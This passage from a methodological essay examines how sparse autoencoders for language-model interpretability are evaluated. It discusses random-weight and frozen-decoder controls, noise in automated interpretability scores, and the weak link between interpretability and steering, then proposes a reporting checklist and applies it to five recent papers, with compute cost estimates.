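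RAVEL and SCR clearly detected the shuffling. Chanin counts TPP as passing too, but TPP's scores were so noisy that telling the versions apart with three runs of each would take a gap of about 0.048, and the actual gap was 0.042. Passing this control doesn't make a benchmark valid, since SCR passed and still ranked a perfect dictionary below ordinary ones.

The frozen decoder's good probing score is less surprising given that its encoder trained normally and sparse probing measures only the encoder. Guessing would also score 0.5, and the random-weights column shows that an SAE that has learned nothing gets about two thirds of the way from there to the original SAE's score.

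### Random networks and scrambled data

Researchers can also train SAEs normally, but on a language model with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* did this. Across a wide range of Pythia model sizes, the SAEs' autointerp and reconstruction scores were often similar to those of SAEs trained on trained models. The latents from a random model may still be interpretable, because the model receives real text and an SAE can pick out individual words, but they reveal nothing about what a model learns in training.

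*What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) used two such controls on a model that classifies particle jets from physics experiments. One was an untrained copy of the model. The other shuffled each of the 128 activation entries separately across tokens, which preserves each entry's distribution but destroys the relationships between entries. Standard SAE metrics could not distinguish the trained model from either control.

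Both the curve and the downstream benchmarks have this limit. Reconstruction error can reveal a damaged dictionary, but it doesn't show whether the activations contained anything worth finding. Better measures may be possible where people have labelled the concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) studied image models and found that three commonly used metrics did not clearly separate trained SAEs from both an untrained SAE and random activations. The paper's own measures, which compare latents with annotated concepts, did separate them.

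### What automated interpretability scores depend on

van der Ben and colleagues varied four parts of the autointerp procedure: the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the description, and the wording of the description. They did this for four scoring methods on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and compared the effects with the effect of changing the SAE architecture.

In every case, the four choices together accounted for more of the variance than architecture did. In simulation scoring, a language model uses a latent's description to predict how strongly the latent activates on each token. On Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores and architecture for less than 7%. Architecture's share was largest for detection scores on Apertus-8B, where it accounted for 11% of the variance and the text collection for 50%.

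Most of this instability is in individual latents. With three of the four methods, the ten best latents under two random draws overlapped about as much as chance would predict, or less. Averages over a whole dictionary are steadier. On Pythia-160M, average detection scores ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four text collections, although average simulation scores ranged from 0.567 to 0.705.

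The study therefore casts more doubt on comparisons between papers and selections of single latents than on comparisons within one paper. With the procedure fixed, the largest difference between two architectures on Pythia-160M was 0.44 standard deviations, between Matryoshka and ReLU SAEs scored by simulation. With about 250 latents per SAE, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.09, so this gap is easy to detect. But the same two SAEs differed by only 0.01 standard deviations when scored by fuzzing, so a reliable difference on one scoring method may be weak evidence about interpretability in general.

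Averaging also gives every latent equal weight, even though a few contribute much more activation than the rest. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined hundreds of SAEs and found that the ten most frequently active latents typically supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input. They also found that the latents with the largest shares were less interpretable than others and more likely to duplicate one another. A random sample of 1,000 latents from a dictionary of 65,000 would include any particular latent only 1.5% of the time, so an average autointerp score would usually miss these high-share latents.

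Sparser SAEs had more of this dominance in 17 of 18 combinations of width and architecture on GPT-2 small. Zhang and Wang ask whether lowering L0 really separates concepts or mainly concentrates activity in a few latents. But part of the trend would appear even if the dominant latents didn't change, because a lower L0 means fewer other latents are active. For example, if ten latents are always active and all active latents have equal values, the share of total activity from those ten rises from 10% to 20% when L0 falls from 100 to 50.

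### Interpretability and steering

Even a reliable interpretability score may not predict whether latents are useful. One use is steering, which adds a latent's decoder direction to the model's activations to push its output towards a concept. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs across five architectures and six sparsity levels on each of three language models. They compared each SAE's autointerp score with its steering score, which rates whether the output expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently.

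The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. If we picked two of the SAEs at random, the more interpretable one would steer better about 65% of the time. The link depended heavily on sparsity:

| Approximate L0 | Rank correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 520 | −0.22 | 0.28 |
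| 820 | −0.05 | 0.85 |

These rows matter more than the overall figure because each compares SAEs at roughly equal L0. Their correlations average 0.17, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The correlation at an L0 of 50 remains significant after correcting for six tests. But each row mixes SAEs from three language models, so some of the agreement may reflect differences between the models, and only five SAEs per row share a model.

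Many latents have little effect when used for steering, so Wang and colleagues also selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering scores by 53% on average over the best existing selection method that uses the model's output. Among the selected latents, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to about zero. The shuffled-decoder control suggests that the link is weak partly because autointerp tests when a latent activates, while steering depends on the direction the latent adds.

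### Dropping the curve or adding controls

One could conclude that researchers should stop using the curve as a target. Absorption can improve it while making latents less useful, and Matching Pursuit has the best reconstruction on *SynthSAEBench* despite poor recovery. Repeatable results don't solve this problem, because a measure of the wrong property can rank the wrong method first every time.

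The other option is to keep the curve and add controls, which is closer to what Karvonen and colleagues recommend. They suggest reporting a range of metrics next to the curve and advise against combining them into one score, since the weights would be arbitrary. Chanin's audit supports keeping the curve because no downstream benchmark separated SAEs as clearly as squared error did, and much of the variation in the downstream scores came from training seeds and checkpoints. Squared error would also expose a shuffled decoder, and explained variance distinguished trained SAEs from frozen ones every time.

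The second conclusion currently has better support, mainly because the alternatives are weak. If researchers chose between similar variants by SCR or a single autointerp score instead of the curve, they would probably choose worse. But a better curve should count as evidence only about reconstruction. When two architectures differ as much as Matryoshka and BatchTopK do, slightly higher FVU is a poor reason to reject one. For variants of a single architecture, researchers could use *SynthSAEBench* to check whether lower FVU at the same L0 goes with better feature recovery.

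Some controls need much more compute than others. Shuffling a decoder needs no training, and an SAE on *SynthSAEBench* takes 15 to 20 minutes to train on an H100 GPU. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen versions of any new architecture and comparing each with the unfrozen version on every metric separately, with several seeds where possible. Their SAEs took 12 hours each on an A100 GPU, so three versions with three seeds each would take 108 GPU-hours at a single operating point.

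## A reporting standard, and how recent papers measure up to it

Gated SAEs and end-to-end SAEs each reportedly need about half as many active latents as ReLU SAEs. End-to-end SAEs are trained to preserve the language model's output, not just its activations. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that no one has compared the two methods under matched conditions or tested whether their gains are additive.

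Researchers can use a lot of compute on a method they chose on weak evidence. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* adopted JumpReLU partly because earlier work had found it slightly better than the alternatives. That choice applied to 336 SAEs for Qwen3-1.7B alone (28 layers, three positions in each, two widths and two sparsity levels).

### The checklist

A paper that claims a better trade-off should report everything in the table below. The last column shows which items come from the nine recommendations in Blalock and colleagues' pruning audit.

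| What to report | Why | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model, layer, activation, training and evaluation tokens, and the formula for every metric | One name can refer to several networks or quantities | Audit |
| Results on at least three language models | The better method can change from model to model | Audit, which asked for three combinations of dataset and architecture |
| At least five operating points, with the methods at equal measured L0 | Curves can cross, and a small mismatch in L0 can look like a gain | Audit for the five points; equal L0 is new |
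| Width, parameter count and training compute of each method | More latents or more training can lower FVU under any method | New |
| Settings searched and number of trials for each method | The best of many trials tends to beat the best of a few | New |
| Means and standard deviations over at least three training seeds | A small gap may be luck | Audit, which gave no number of seeds |
| Scores of a dictionary with random parts | Some metrics give high scores to dictionaries that have learned little | New; the audit's control was usually the unpruned network |
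| The models, layers and range of L0 that the claim covers | A Pareto improvement exists only over a stated range | New |
| Public code, trained dictionaries and raw scores | Other teams can add missing metrics and baselines | New; the audit asked only that compared methods share code |

The audit also recommended plotting each curve beside its competitors' curves and reporting two measures of size and two of accuracy, because there is no reason to leave one out. These recommendations need little change for dictionaries, where the equivalent is to report both FVU and loss recovered.

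The audit also recommended reporting the set-up details in one structured place. *AdaptiveK* shows why this helps. Its abstract mentions ten language models, but its conclusion mentions eight. Readers have to work out that the other two are probably BERT and T5, which appear in the appendix without baselines.

Blalock and colleagues did not count toy models towards their three combinations, since results on them may not carry over to real networks. But artificial data is more useful for dictionaries than for pruning, because the true features are known, so a comparison should include it in addition to the three language models.

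The case for testing on several models is strongest for metrics other than reconstruction. In *ViSAEBench*, Gohil, Sheng and Feng trained 60 SAEs on activations from five image models. The choice of image model explained over 60% of the variance on five of their seven metrics, and over 90% on three. The SAEs' own settings mattered more than the image model only for reconstruction error. A good score on a single model may therefore be due more to that model than to the SAE.

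The random control is the newest item and comes from Korznikov and colleagues' tests of frozen SAEs. It matters less for a paper that reports only FVU, because explained variance clearly separated frozen SAEs from trained ones.

### Five recent papers

The next table applies the standard's main items to five papers from 2025 and 2026. The papers are not a systematic sample, so they can't show how common each practice is. Four claim a better trade-off between sparsity and fidelity. The fifth, by Deshpande, makes the narrower claim that a new loss preserves more linear readouts at about the same L0 and reconstruction error.

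| Paper | Operating points per method | Language models | Training seeds | Tuning | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AdaptiveK* | Six for each baseline, one main setting for the new method | Eight with baselines | Not reported | Lists the baselines' sparsity settings; varies several other settings for the new method only | None on the curves |
| Brzozowski and Chung | Four for ReLU SAEs | Two | Three, stated for one reconstruction figure | One learning rate for all; the new method adds no settings | No figures in the text |
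| Deshpande | One | One, plus a second for a probing test | Three pairs | Seven values of the new loss weight, with a selection rule fixed in advance | Confidence interval for each pair |
| Zhuo and colleagues | One | One | Not reported | Shared settings for the TopK methods; an unstated number of runs for JumpReLU | None |
| *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* | About six at each width on two models | Three | Three, for fine-tuning only | One form of the new function for all; up to three extra rounds to match L0 | Standard deviations in the main table |

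None of the five papers meets the whole standard, and none includes a dictionary with random parts in its main comparison. But each does some things well.

*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* comes closest to meeting the standard. Its method replaces a trained SAE's fixed activation function with a trainable ratio of two polynomials, then fine-tunes the result. In the main table, the new SAEs' L0 is within 2% of the original's. The paper also compares 51 SAEs on Pythia-160M with their upgraded versions on three metrics, and reports 116 wins, 26 ties and 11 losses for the upgraded versions.

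All 11 losses are at an L0 of 40 or below, but the abstract describes the gains as consistent across the full range of sparsity tested. Limiting the claim to a range, such as an L0 above 40, would have been more accurate.

The paper's standard deviations also help readers find a weak result. Fine-tuning reduced the squared error of one JumpReLU SAE on Gemma-2-2B from 0.468 to an average of 0.464, with a standard deviation of 0.007 between runs. This gain could easily be noise, although the paper counts it as an improvement. Even these standard deviations are probably too low for a claim about the method in general, because all three runs start from the same trained SAE.

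Fine-tuning also gives the new SAEs extra training, and the paper includes a control for this. It repeats the whole procedure on Pythia-160M with the new function frozen, so that only the encoder and decoder can change:

| Original SAE | Squared error before fine-tuning | After, function frozen | After, function trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.60 | 2.54 | 1.69 |
| JumpReLU | 1.34 | 1.33 | 1.31 |
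| TopK | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.24 |

Extra training explains little of the large gain over ReLU. The gains over JumpReLU and TopK are much smaller, and this table has no standard deviations, so we can't tell whether the 0.02-point difference for JumpReLU is real.

Deshpande covered only one operating point, a target L0 of 32, but used a better procedure for choosing settings than the other four papers. The rule, applied to short training runs, was to pick the smallest weight on the new loss that lowered readout distortion by at least 10% while keeping reconstruction error within 1% of the baseline's. Deshpande fixed that weight before training the three final pairs and scoring them on different text.

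The confidence intervals in that paper cover evaluation noise for each trained pair, as Deshpande says. The paper gives all three results, so readers can calculate the interval across training runs. Distortion fell by 10.6%, 11.4% and 10.8%, an average of 10.9% with a 95% interval from about 10.0% to 11.9%. The effect is therefore reliable for this layer of GPT-2 small, though the paper gives no evidence about other sparsity levels.

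*AdaptiveK* tests more language models than the other papers and gives every baseline six sparsity settings. It reports that training on Gemma-2-2B took about 185 hours for its own SAE and 230 to 233 hours for each baseline. The paper presents needing only one run as an advantage, since training a baseline at six sparsity levels would take more than six times as long. That may save time for someone who wants one good SAE, but a single run gives only one point, which is too little to show that the whole curve has moved.

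*AdaptiveK*'s baselines may also be undertrained. At its batch size of 2,048, its 250,000 activations allow only about 122 training steps, while SAEBench's training data would allow about 244,000. Matching the training data was right, but the result may reflect which method learns fastest in the first hundred steps.

Brzozowski and Chung could meet most of the standard with little extra work. They test three widths, and their method adds no settings, so training both methods with the same recipe is reasonable. A training run takes about 13 minutes on one H100 GPU. Their ReLU comparison needs 48 runs (two methods, four penalties, three widths and two models), or about 10 GPU-hours. Adding a fifth penalty and running every configuration with three seeds would raise this to 180 runs, or about 39 GPU-hours.

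Zhuo and colleagues state their formulas, report FVU by layer and have published their transcoder's weights. They have the best reason for not repeating runs, because each one takes thousands of GPU-hours.

### What the standard costs

The obvious objection is that few teams can afford all this. For two methods on one layer of one model, a full version of the standard might need these runs:

| Purpose | Calculation | Training runs |
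|---|---|---|
| Tuning | 2 methods × 10 trials, at one L0 | 20 |
| Trade-off curves | 2 methods × 5 L0 values × 3 seeds | 30 |
| Random controls | 3 frozen versions × 3 seeds, at one L0 | 9 |
| Total | | 59 |

At 13 minutes each, 59 runs take about 13 GPU-hours, and doing them on each of three models takes 38. Most teams that train SAEs have enough compute for this. Methods with a sparsity penalty will need some more runs to reach the target L0.

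One of Zhuo and colleagues' runs would take 4,900 GPU-hours, so the same 59 runs at that scale would need almost 290,000. No reviewer should ask for that much compute, so large runs need a minimum version of the standard, with the full version applied at a smaller scale.

A paper needs at least one large run of the new method and one of the strongest baseline, at the same L0. If the baseline can't hit that L0 exactly, the paper needs two baseline runs, one with a higher L0 and one with a lower L0. It should also include everything that needs no further training, such as formulas, trial counts, scores by layer and the trained weights. With one seed per method, the paper can report the gap at that L0 but can't claim a Pareto improvement.

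The smaller experiment then supplies the curve and an estimate of the noise. Zhuo and colleagues' scaling study already includes a transcoder with a quarter of the latents. If compute scales with width, training two methods at that size with three seeds each would take about as much compute as one and a half full runs.

Using a smaller language model would save more. A cross-layer transcoder has 78 decoders for a 12-layer model and 666 for a 36-layer one. Each decoder is also smaller if the model's activation vectors are shorter.

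Small experiments can't replace large ones, because the better method sometimes changes with model size, and the noise may differ too. A paper should therefore report the two sets of results separately and state which set supports each claim.

Even very small experiments can be informative when they include the spread. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* trained TopK SAEs on artificial data with known features, using three seeds per setting:

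| L0 | Squared error | Standard deviation | Share of features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0106 | 0.0021 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 0.0010 | 0.53 |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 0.0001 | 0.23 |
| 13 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.11 |

The noise is about 63% of the error at an L0 of 6 but only 15% at an L0 of 9, so a standard deviation measured at one setting would have been misleading at the other. In the table, recovery also gets worse as reconstruction improves. At an L0 of 4, the TopK SAEs recovered all 22 of the well-represented features with every seed, while SAEs with an L1 penalty recovered 77% on average.

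### Whether standards worked in pruning

Along with their recommendations, Blalock and colleagues released ShrinkBench, an open-source library that automates many of them. A researcher writes a function that selects which weights to remove. ShrinkBench then prunes a standard pretrained network, fine-tunes it by a standard procedure and calculates the metrics for several compression ratios and random seeds. By default, all methods therefore start from the same network and use the same fine-tuning.

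The library includes five simple baselines: layerwise and global versions of both magnitude and gradient pruning, and random pruning. Blalock and colleagues used these baselines to prune more than 800 networks, including the networks in their experiments on starting weights and crossing curves.

Three years later, Wang and colleagues still called the state of pruning confusing. The most common set-up, S2, still did not control fine-tuning, which ShrinkBench standardises.

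This doesn't prove that the standard failed. Wang and colleagues' main table draws on 11 earlier papers besides L1-norm pruning. Only two of them appeared after 2020, the year of the audit, and most of the others could not have followed the audit's advice. Practice was still uneven by 2026, when *SPRUNN* included many comparisons but another paper left out baselines.

ShrinkBench may also have suited only some pruning methods. Describing a method as a function that picks weights to remove is more natural for magnitude pruning than for methods such as variational dropout, which learn what to remove during training. The library's fixed fine-tuning procedure could also disadvantage methods that need a different learning rate.

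Shared tools seem to have spread further among sparse dictionary methods. Three of the five papers in the table use SAEBench's metrics, dictionaries or evaluation procedure. *AdaptiveK* builds on the open-source training library `dictionary_learning`, and so do Brzozowski and Chung. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* could compare itself with so many SAEs only because SAEBench had published them. By contrast, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* promised to release its code and weights in the months after publication, so readers could not immediately check its results.

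The five papers mostly fall short on items that shared tools don't supply, such as additional seeds and the number of tuning trials. If other papers show the same pattern, building those items into the tools would help more than another list of recommendations. For example, a training library could log every trial and print the count next to the final score.

### When everyone uses the same benchmark

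Shared benchmarks also carry a risk. *AdaptiveK*, Brzozowski and Chung, and *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* all report results on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. If researchers repeatedly develop methods on one layer, they will tend to keep the ideas that happen to work there, even if no one cheats. Running more seeds won't reveal this, because every seed uses the same layer.

The checklist reduces this risk because it specifies what to report but not which model or layer to use. Researchers can still report results on the common layer, so that readers can compare papers, and add results on a model or layer they did not look at while developing the method. A method that outperforms others only on the common layer was probably tuned to it.

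Deshpande did something similar with text, tuning on one range of a large web collection and running the main evaluation on another. For a later test of the language model's predictions, Deshpande fixed the metric, the sample size and the acceptable margin before opening a third, unused range. Using separate ranges protects against choosing settings that suit only one sample of text, though all three ranges came from the same collection and all the tests used the same layer.

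A method can also improve a metric without improving the dictionary. Feature absorption lowers L0 while making latents less useful, and testing on a new sample of text won't reveal the problem. This is another reason to test on artificial data, where researchers can generate new features for each evaluation and check directly whether a dictionary has recovered them.

### Exploratory work

A strict standard that allowed only complete comparisons to be published could also delay some useful methods or keep them from appearing at all. The first version of a good method may lose to a baseline that researchers have tuned for years, and a student with one GPU may not be able to run 59 experiments.

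The requirements should depend on what a paper claims. Blalock and colleagues asked reviewers to be stricter with papers that claim to offer a better pruning method, which leaves room for papers that only describe an idea. A team with one run can report that a new dictionary had lower FVU than one baseline at an L0 of 40, and readers can decide whether to test it further.

Deshpande's paper limits two claims to what the experiments support. In the probing test on Pythia-160M, the new SAE did slightly worse than the baseline. Deshpande had trained only one pair and presents the result as evidence about that pair, not about the method in general. Deshpande also tried a simpler alternative to the new loss, but none of its five settings reached the reconstruction error planned for the comparison, so Deshpande leaves open whether the new loss is better.
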